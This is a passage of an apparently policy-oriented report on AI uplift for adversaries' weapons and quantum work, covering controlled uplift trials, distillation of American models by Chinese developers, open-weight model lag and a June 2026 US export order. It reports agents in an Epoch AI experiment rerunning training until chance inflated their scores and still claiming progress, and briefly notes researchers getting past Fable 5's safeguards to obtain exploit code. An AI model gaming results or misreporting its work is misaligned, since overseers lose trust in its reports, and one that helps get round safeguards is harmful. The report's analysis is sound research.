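The Beijing experiments come close to showing that an adversary's quantum programme has used a frontier model, but they do not establish it. Both groups ran their agents in Anthropic's Claude Code but replaced Claude with Chinese models. Xu and colleagues trained their model on records from an earlier agent and do not say which model that agent used. It could have been American or Chinese. None of the six weapons cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 involved quantum computers.

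Such agents save China time, but less than one might expect from the headline figures. If a laboratory takes 40 working days to make and cool a new chip and three more to calibrate it, an agent that calibrates it in half a day shortens the design cycle by about 6%. Faster calibration helps more on a finished machine, which needs repeated recalibration, because the machine is available for more hours and its experts are free for other work. There is little sign so far that language models give China lower error rates than its own experts achieve. Since a fairly small Chinese model was good enough for the 112-qubit processor, cutting off access to American models would probably do little to hinder China's calibration work.

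A country with no quantum computing programme would get much less help with building its own machine, because it would have no chip to calibrate, no archive of past results and no experienced engineers whose habits it could turn into Skills. It could use an agent to run experiments over the internet on someone else's quantum computer, with the owner's permission, but it would need a specialist to notice when the agent had measured the wrong thing.

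Just Security's claim that AI advice will lower barriers in quantum computing seems most plausible for a country between these two, with a working refrigerator, a few qubits and only two or three people who know how to run them. An AI agent could spare those people months of routine measurement. The country would still have to make thousands of good qubits before its machine threatened encryption.

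## Trials of how much AI help improves people's technical work

The Beijing physicists timed an AI agent against an expert, but an adversary usually has its own engineers and would use AI to help them. Measuring that help requires comparing people who have AI with similar people who don't. A model's test score isn't enough, because it doesn't measure what a person can do with the model or could have done without it.

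Suppose a model gets 90% of the questions in an engineering exam right. If engineers with a search engine already score 85%, the model can't help them much. If they score 20%, it could help a lot, but only if they ask it good questions and can tell when to trust it. It could also slow them down if checking its answers takes longer than doing the work without it.

In a controlled trial, researchers give similar people the same task, let some of them use AI and compare the results. They normally choose at random who gets AI, since otherwise the most motivated or skilled people might choose it for themselves. Those without AI can usually still use the internet, because a real adversary would have that anyway.

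A high score on capability tests doesn't guarantee that a model will do good work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capability.

The trials below come from biology, attack planning and programming, not from conventional weapons engineering, so they are indirect evidence about missiles and chip factories.

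### Novices at a screen

The largest gains come from work people do entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026) gave problems from eight biology benchmarks to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Ten, from subjects such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between AI and the internet alone. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and most of them did a single long computing task with or without AI. The main models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, date from the first half of 2025.

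AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, meaning the ratio of the two groups' odds of answering correctly. Accuracy was about three and a half times as high with AI, which is still a very large effect.

Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. On one hard virology test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, experts 22.2%, and novices without AI 5.1%. The experts could not use AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time.

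AI made no clear difference on one long design task, where novices scored 53.4% with it and 58.2% without it. Both groups had received the published paper that described the method, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this left them mainly needing to read rather than search for information. The result is uncertain because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer. If the explanation is right, much of the gain elsewhere came from help with finding information, and that help would be less useful to a weapons programme that already has the right documents.

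The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices with AI scored 25%. The novices were also overconfident. When people said they were completely confident in an answer, they were right about 45% of the time with AI and 35% without it. Even with AI, a team that acted on every such answer would waste a lot of hardware.

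An adviser also has to improve work that others have started. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this separately in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, an Amazon study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack plans. Some non-experts planned with a model from the start. Others planned without one, then used one to revise their plans in a second session. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

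The study confirmed a material gain only for radiological plans, although answers in other fields sometimes earned expert-level ratings. No group revised its plans without AI, which weakens the study's measure of revision. People often improve a plan when they look at it again, so some of any improvement in the second session could have happened without AI.

### Novices at the bench

AI helped novices much less with hands-on laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial by Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. Of these, 77 had AI and internet access, and 76 had internet access alone. Each participant worked alone on five tasks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.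 The models were the best that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered in mid-2025, with their safety classifiers switched off.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) finished the three core tasks. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

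The trial is evidence against a very large effect. If AI had improved the odds as much as it did in on-screen tasks, about 17 of the 77 people would have finished instead of four. Specialists and experienced forecasters had also expected more, predicting on average that 27% would succeed with AI and 12% without it.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little:

- The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.
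- On one core task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, and the AI group got there about six days sooner.
- Pooling all the tasks gives an estimated 1.4-fold improvement on a typical one, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI makes things worse) to 2.62.

The researchers chose the pooled analysis after the trial, when they knew how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis. Together, though, these figures make a small benefit more likely than none.

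A smaller study looks more favourable to AI. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited ten employees of the Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1, a model from late 2024, completed a three-day procedure at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet.

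This is very weak evidence. If AI had made no difference, a random split would still have put at least three of the four successful participants in the AI group about 26% of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which makes it harder to tell what AI contributed. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the study a pilot and say it was too small to produce statistically significant results.

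Trials like these quickly go out of date. Developers released four new frontier models during the Active Site trial, which took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to a senior author's reflections published by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026).

### Why the gains shrank

The most likely explanation for the difference in results between on-screen tasks and laboratory work is the kind of work involved. Both of the larger studies tested novices, and the age of the models can't explain the difference because both studies used models of about the same generation.

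A mistake in laboratory instructions can do more damage than a mistake on a test because it can ruin every step that follows. In the Active Site trial, people with AI asked for their first materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. In an early version of the Los Alamos study, a model with vision and speech repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the study, points out that such confident mistakes can waste hours and tempt people to improvise unsafely.

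Some skills are also easier to show than to describe. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The AI group's opinion of AI fell between weeks two and eight, while the group without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

The novices may have used AI badly. Four in ten never uploaded a picture, though a model might have spotted a problem in one. But people who used AI more, or uploaded more pictures, did no better on the one task where the researchers could check. More skilful use might still have helped. The on-screen study also suggests this, because novices using the models did worse than the models did alone. An expert would probably ask better questions and reject more of the bad answers. Benchmarks don't reveal this problem because specialists write the questions in their own vocabulary.

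### Is tacit knowledge overrated?

Some researchers think that tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice, was never as large a barrier as analysts assumed. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, argue that safety assessments that rely on this barrier are falsely reassuring. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemistry to make an explosive. From this case and earlier attempts to document work with viruses, they identify what a technical project needs to succeed and argue that a language model can put it into words. They then talked with three models from 2024 and report that all three gave accurate guidance for a demanding virology procedure.

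The bench trials were not designed to address this argument, but they support part of it. More than half of the Active Site novices without AI succeeded at a task that experts had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. Tacit knowledge was a weaker barrier for that task than the experts thought.

The trials give much less support to the claim that models already let motivated people overcome the barrier. Brent and McKelvey checked whether the instructions were correct, not whether a beginner could carry them out. In the Active Site trial, novices had newer models and a fully equipped laboratory, yet nearly all of them failed to finish, and AI did not change that. The Norwegian case shows that one determined person can succeed, but not how many others tried and failed.

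Brent and McKelvey could fairly answer that paid students with 156 hours each are a poor stand-in for someone prepared to spend years on a project, and an eight-week trial can't settle that. But the trial does suggest that evidence that instructions are good should count for less than evidence that people can follow them.

### Experienced programmers

METR's trials studied experts working on software, which is closer to engineering than biology is. In 2025 METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list tasks from their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. With the tools of early 2025, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. METR also reported a surprising gap between the developers' estimates and the actual times. Weapons engineers' claims that AI has sped them up are therefore weak evidence that it has.

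By 2026 the 19% slowdown was out of date. METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025, and Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why that trial broke down. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had withheld some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them unaided. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

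The tasks on which AI saved the most time were therefore the ones most likely to be missing. Even so, the ten developers who returned from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less. The range around each estimate includes a small slowdown. METR (2026) thinks the true gains are probably larger but regards its data as very weak evidence of how much larger. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove some people away, and it could not reliably measure the time of developers who ran several agents at once.

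METR has since run a pilot that gave everyone AI and varied the model. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot shows that a newer model can help a lot even when people already have a good one, but it doesn't measure how much AI helps compared with working without it, since everyone had AI.

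Faster programming does not always make a whole organisation produce more. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made programmers more productive, but the firms' output did not rise by as much. With agents, the obstacle was checking the code, as reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. A rocket team faces a similar but longer delay when it waits for a test firing.

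Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests a larger effect, though it does not come from a trial. In an 11-week assessment summarised in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and METR tentatively credited AI help with about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

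### Inventing a method without help

An adversary short of experts might want AI agents to do the research instead. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested for Epoch AI whether agents could do this. They asked two agents to invent a new way of training AI models and compared the results with a recent human method that neither agent had seen. Each agent had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access.

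GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 15% of the human method's gain. A more generous estimate of 35% leaves out how much Sol's method slowed training. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both agents still reported progress. They had repeated almost identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and they acknowledged in their own records that this would inflate the results. A weapons team without a specialist to check such a report could spend months building on it.

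Newer models did better, but probably because they had learned of the human method during training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly recreating that method, but did not match the original. Fable 5 also fell short, even when given the paper. Owen and Bye infer that models have difficulty both coming up with an idea and carrying it out.

The experiment covers only one invention, and it tested agents alone, so it doesn't measure how much they would help a human researcher. It also doesn't show that AI can't make discoveries. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that agents now make progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify, but argues that AI research can involve much more. In the Epoch AI experiment, random variation could be mistaken for success, as it can in a chip factory.

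### From the trials to weapons and factories

| Study | People and work | Models | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices, laboratory | Late 2024 | 3 of 5 finished at the first attempt, against 1 of 5 |
| METR, original trial | 16 expert programmers | Early 2025 | Tasks took 19% longer |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices, on screen | Early to mid-2025 | Accuracy over 17%, against about 5% |
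| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, laboratory | Mid-2025 | 5.2% finished, against 6.6% |
| METR, second trial | 57 expert programmers | Late 2025 | Tasks took 18% less time (returning developers) or 4% less (new ones) |

All of these models were at least about a year old by December 2026. The figures probably understate what current models can do for work on a computer, as METR's pilot with Fable 5 suggests. It is less clear how much the laboratory results would improve with better models, because better answers don't give a beginner manual skill.

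The results from on-screen tasks apply best to weapons software. The Yemeni rocket team, for example, knew about rockets but seems to have lacked software engineers, so in software its members were closer to Zhang's novices than to METR's experts. People in that position may gain the most from AI because it supplies a skill they don't have at all, but they are also badly placed to notice its mistakes before a rocket fails. The Chinese electronic-warfare researcher was in a similar but safer position, since he or she probably understood jamming and could judge whether the program's answers made sense.

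Gains shrink again when the design cycle includes building and testing hardware. If design takes 10 days and building and testing take 20, an 18% saving in design time shortens the whole cycle by only 6%.

The results of these trials apply least well to chip fabrication. A factory's engineers are experts doing physical work, and none of the trials tested experts on physical tasks. The engineers would recognise more of a model's errors than a student would, but they have less to learn from it. Trial participants also had a stocked laboratory, whereas a country under export controls must first obtain its machines and materials.

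A large measured uplift might have a smaller effect on the final outcome. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters what they would conclude if a repeat of the Active Site trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Someone who wants to cause harm needs more than one skill, as does a state that wants a missile.

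In its account of the Active Site trial, METR calls for studies of expert teams but warns that experts are harder to recruit and success at novel research is harder to define. For weapons, researchers could start with a harmless task. They could give student rocket teams the same target altitude, let half of the teams use AI, and count how many launches each team needs to reach it.

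## Copying American models and using open-weight ones

Most of the models in these trials run on computers that an American company controls, and the company can block any user it identifies. An adversary may be able to do without that service by training its own model on an American model's answers, or by downloading an open-weight model and running it privately. The value of restricting American models depends on how good these substitutes are and how soon they become available.

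### How distillation works

Developers who distil a strong model call it the teacher, and they call the usually smaller model that they train on its outputs the student. They give the teacher a large set of questions or tasks, throw out the poor answers and train the student on the rest. Each training step changes the student's weights slightly to reduce

−log P(teacher's answer | question)

where P is the probability that the student would have given the same answer. If the student would almost certainly have given it anyway, this quantity is close to zero and there is little left to learn. The finished student runs on its owner's computers without the teacher.

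AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a typical project. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to teams short of computing power because they can reuse the result of one expensive query.

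Distillation is legal and common around the world, although OpenAI and Anthropic both have restrictions on using their models' outputs to build competing ones. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) quotes Trevor Koverko, co-founder of an AI data company, who said that distillation moves selected abilities into a cheaper private system but does not bring "independence from frontier AI".

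### What Chinese military researchers copied

In July 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents on distillation for defence purposes. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, had analysed more than 60 of the papers, and Reuters found about two dozen further military-linked cases. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) carries the story, which includes these examples:

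| Institution | American model | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| PLA Unit 96941, military intelligence and cyber warfare | GPT-3.5 | Summarised sensitive software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries to run entirely within military networks |
| North University of China, close to the weapons industry | Claude 3 Haiku | Generated training data for a program that sorts text for social media monitoring |
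| PLA National University of Defence Technology | None named | Shrank an image-processing model so that drones could analyse live video with communications cut |
| Academy of Military Sciences | None named | Ran a target-recognition model on tactical hardware in simulated operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines |

The projects in the bottom two rows of the table are much closer to weapons than those in the top two, but Reuters does not name an American model in either of them. In the drone project, and apparently in the naval one, developers used distillation to make a model small enough to run on equipment in the field. A developer can do that with its own large model as the teacher, so blocking access to American services would not prevent it.

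Cheung thinks the papers show that Chinese military scientists are systematically capturing the reasoning steps of Western models as well as their answers, and adapting them for surveillance, cyber warfare and tactical decisions. Copying the reasoning would be more valuable than copying answers alone, because a student model that learns how to work through a problem can apply the method to new ones. The two named American examples don't show this very clearly, however, since summarising code and sorting posts require little reasoning.

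The copied models were also old. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and the PLA unit published its paper in 2025. Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest Claude model of early 2024. Its successor, Claude 3.5 Haiku, scores 128 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, while the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 142. A Chinese institute could now do either job better with a free Chinese model. But papers appear long after the work they describe, and armies don't publish everything, so secret projects may well have used newer models.

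Anthropic told Reuters that it does not sell access to Claude in China and that a copied model may lose the original's safeguards. OpenAI and the PLA did not respond. Chinese researchers have also begun to worry about their own models being copied. In January 2026, a paper from the PLA's Army Engineering University proposed ways to stop outsiders from reconstructing a model's abilities from its public outputs.

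### The 151 million exchanges

Anthropic says Chinese companies have copied newer models on a far larger scale. Its September 2026 publication on misuse describes campaigns by seven Chinese AI developers since February and gives totals for five. The daily averages below assume that each campaign ran for the whole period.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
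| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Operators linked to Alibaba exchanged about 14,000 messages with Claude for every training example in the Shanghai project. They wanted Claude's reasoning on programming and long tasks, the kind of work the Yemeni and Russian teams had used it for. Anthropic calls this the largest such campaign it has measured.

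These totals are better evidence of effort than of results, and nobody outside Alibaba can tell how much Claude improved its Qwen models. Alibaba used some exchanges only to clean up or grade other data, and it also used Claude to help with its own AI research. Anthropic says the transcripts helped train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but Epoch AI's list dates the first Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 models to between February and April 2026, before the 151 million exchanges took place. Anthropic may have meant earlier exchanges or later versions of those models.

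Alibaba had already faced a smaller accusation. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reported on a letter in which Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, a story in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, wrote that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that distillation was common practice and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". In September Anthropic also accused SenseTime of training on exchanges with Claude bought from data vendors.

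None of the companies appears to have replied publicly to the September totals. Moonshot has denied a separate accusation, made in July by the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, that it trained Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable model. It said Kimi K3 came from its own innovations. Anthropic has a commercial interest in saying that its rivals copy its models, but it also holds the logs, and a denial without details does little to weaken its account.

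It is less clear whether a copied model picks up dangerous skills. Anthropic's experiments suggest that a copied model can gain abilities in biology and hacking even when the exchanges it is trained on contain little about either, because better reasoning helps with almost everything. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests nearly the opposite. It notes that American companies block advanced hacking requests, so anyone copying their public models collects few examples of that skill.

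Tests of Kimi K3 fit The Decoder's explanation. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, found that the strongest American models took full control of the target program in 20 of 41 tasks on average. Kimi K3 never did, although it ranked near the top in ordinary programming. But the American companies may simply have put more work into hacking skills, and the explanation assumes that Moonshot copied Claude, which Moonshot denies.

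Zhipu's behaviour is more direct evidence that safeguards limit what other developers can copy from a model. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up when the safeguards degraded the results, and turned to models whose safeguards its staff thought were weaker. Classifiers for weapons engineering might have a similar effect, but nobody has published a test of this.

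### How far behind open-weight models are

Instead of copying a model, an adversary can download an open-weight one. For each leading open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Other estimates of the lag apply much the same idea to different skills. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers the length of task a model can complete, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs.

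| Skill | Lag of open-weight models | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, best model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 93 days on 3 December 2026 | Raschka |
| General ability, best American model (Amazon Ergo) | 177 days on 3 December 2026 | Raschka |
| General ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Long tasks | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
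| Hacking | 6–7 months | Barry |

The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The lag in general ability shows no clear long-term trend, since Epoch AI's average was about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. These figures compare only public models, and the American companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

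Mozilla's figure shows what such a lag means in practice. The length of task that closed models can complete half the time doubles about every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months corresponds to a ratio of

2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

When the best closed model can complete programming tasks that take a person 12 hours half the time, the best open-weight model can complete tasks of about seven hours at the same rate. A weapons team using the open-weight model could therefore hand over about a day's programming instead of a day and a half's. These figures come from Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, but they are close to Epoch AI's.

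The lags are longer for hacking and furniture assembly than for general ability. None of these tests measures weapons engineering, so a model that is three months behind on average may lag by a different amount in writing flight software. For example, Kimi K3's software hit far fewer vehicles than Opus 5's in the drone tests.

Small groups also lag further behind the frontier than governments do, because the largest open-weight models need expensive computers. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models that run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year. An armed group that cannot rent computing power abroad may therefore have to use models that trail the frontier by up to a year.

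Some open models offer an adversary little help. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) presents Apertus 1.5, a Swiss family of models whose weights, data and code are all public. Before releasing it in October 2026, the developers questioned it by hand on subjects including dual-use technology and insurgency, and reportedly got no useful military or dual-use help in the cases they tried. This is reassuring about Apertus, but it can't be extended to open-weight models in general, because the largest Apertus model has only 70 billion parameters and the developers acknowledge that fully open models like theirs trail those that publish only their weights.

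### What a few months are worth

Restricting American models can be worthwhile even if adversaries can use open-weight ones instead. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time. Defenders can use the strongest closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers have anything comparable without safeguards. As long as closed models keep improving, an adversary who depends on open-weight ones stays months behind. The developer of a closed model can also watch for misuse, strengthen its safeguards and ban users, but it permanently loses those options if it publishes the weights.

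The behaviour of Chinese companies supports this argument. They had capable models of their own, yet according to Anthropic, they set up thousands of false accounts to obtain Claude's answers. They would hardly have gone to that expense if the lag made no difference to them.

How long a restriction delays an adversary depends on the work. Suppose a new American model cuts design time from ten days to two, and an equally good open-weight model follows 120 days later. A rocket team needs ten design cycles, each with 20 days of building and testing. With the American model, it finishes in 220 days. Without it, the team completes four cycles at the old speed, switches to the open-weight model and finishes in 252 days, 32 days later than it would have with the American model.

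A team that tests its designs in a half-day simulation would need 25 days with the American model and 105 without it, a delay of 80 days. A team would lose the full 120 days only if it could do nothing useful until the open-weight model arrived.

A delay of one month hardly matters to a missile programme that lasts ten years, although the team may lose another month with each later improvement. Eighty days could matter a lot in a war where both sides keep changing their drones and jammers. Restrictions therefore seem to help most against work like the Russian swarm's software and least against work like chipmaking. The benefit also depends on defenders using the time, and it is easier to patch software in a few months than to build new air defences.

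### Comparable models from other countries

Export controls achieve little if the buyer can get comparable goods elsewhere, a weakness lawyers call foreign availability. It gives critics of restrictions on AI models a strong argument. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that on its release in July 2026, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one evaluator's tests of web-interface programming. It also ranked above Anthropic's previous flagship in general text tasks and cost 40% less. Its weights were due to become free to download less than two weeks after its release.

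People who use AI models for weapons work also don't need the best one. None of those in Anthropic's six cases used Fable. An American company published the weights of Amazon Ergo on 1 December, and Ergo now matches Fable 5's general score. Anyone can therefore download a model with about the same general ability as the ones those users had.

The foreign model may even be more helpful than a stronger American one. In the joint British and American study, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to attack computer systems. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full abilities, which an ordinary user can't do. The scores therefore overstate the practical gap between a guarded American model and an unguarded Chinese one.

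Restrictions can also leave governments with less information. Anthropic learned about the Yemeni rocket only because the cell was using Claude. If the cell had run an open-weight model on its own computers, no company could have seen the work, banned the accounts or warned anyone.

These are good arguments, but part of the foreign supply is American. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. One customer, probably linked to the PLA, was using what they thought was Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of a person in Chengdu. Another, an IT operator handling data from a Russian agency associated with the Ministry of Defence, thought he was using DeepSeek. Such customers would notice if Chinese access to Claude were cut, even though they never chose an American model.

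The foreign models might also improve more slowly if their developers could not train on American outputs. A US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason China has narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had mattered too. If the official is right, controls on access could lengthen the lag, which would answer much of the objection. The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, but the gap has ranged from four to 14 months, so a change of a few months after a new restriction would be hard to interpret.

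Foreign availability is a strong objection when a user needs textbook knowledge or ordinary programming, but a weaker one for specialised work such as flight software, where the substitutes have so far been much worse.

### Small systems inside weapons

In *The LLM Mirage* (2026), Gupta and Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, argue that American policy has concentrated on the wrong kind of AI. Their "mirage" is the belief that a system's danger depends mainly on the computing power used to build it. A 2023 executive order, for instance, singled out models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Gupta and Reddie argue that an adversary can build useful military systems far below any such threshold by combining specialised data, efficient methods and ordinary hardware.

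Their best example is Ukraine, whose army uses models with millions of parameters, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. These run on chips roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200, a processor for large AI systems. They also cite Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training software to find the radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers, a task that does not require a language model.

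The two most military examples in the Reuters review, a small image model for drones and a target-recognition model, give this position some further support. So do specialised systems that lay out radio chips better than their designers can explain. In all of these cases, the scarce ingredient was good data or a good simulator, and restricting access to Claude or GPT would not affect access to either.

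Some of the evidence in *The LLM Mirage* is weaker. It includes a dataset for recognising destroyers, which shows that somebody wanted this capability but doesn't show that any missile has it. Gupta and Reddie also note that Chinese companies trained DeepSeek-R1 and Hunyuan-Large on chips that complied with American export rules. This is a good argument against relying on chip controls, but both are large language models, so it doesn't show that such models matter less for weapons.

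Their criticism also concerns thresholds for computing power, not access to an AI adviser. A large model may matter for weapons mainly because it helps people build small ones. A small model can steer a drone towards a vehicle, but someone still has to collect the images, write the training code, fit the model onto a chip and find out why it fails. The Russian team used Claude for much of this work while building a swarm that would carry its own small models.

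Gupta and Reddie would replace computing thresholds with regularly updated tests of what a system can do. Their definition of AI weaponisation covers systems that cause harm or give one side an advantage in conflict, and those that "materially facilitate such effects". A target-recognition program would qualify even if it had needed little computing power. So would a language model that could reliably write working guidance software, wherever its weights were stored.

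## The June 2026 US order and other limits on access

In June 2026 the US government barred every foreign national from two of Anthropic's models for 18 days. The law firm HSF Kramer calls this the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. Officials were worried about hacking, not weapons design, but the episode is still the best evidence so far of what happens when a government tries to restrict foreign access to an AI adviser the way it restricts exports of machine tools.

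### From release to reinstatement

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to everyone. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted organisations could use it for defensive cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reported Fable 5's release the same day in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*.

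The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it ordered the company to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent the letter. According to a customer's later complaint, summarised in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply or face civil and criminal penalties.

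Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available.

On 26 June, Commerce sent a second letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, as well as foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

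Anthropic's notices are the best source for these dates, because two of the law firms made small mistakes. Mayer Brown says the second letter came one week after the first, but it came two weeks after, and HSF Kramer wrongly dates the release of Mythos 5 to April.

### What the government was worried about

Officials acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later found that weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. None of these accounts gives missiles, radar or other weapons work as a reason for the order.

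Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the problem minor, but its view has some outside support. Tech Policy Press mentions a security researcher who saw the underlying work and considered it defensive research. Tech Policy Press also describes a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it by distillation. Anthropic says the government never raised this concern.

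The second explanation, that the order was meant to stop a foreign rival from copying the model, would fit a ban on foreign access better. A weakness in a model's safeguards is just as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one, so barring foreigners is an odd way to deal with it. But one anonymous source is weak evidence, and the government has not published its reasons.

### The "is informed" letter

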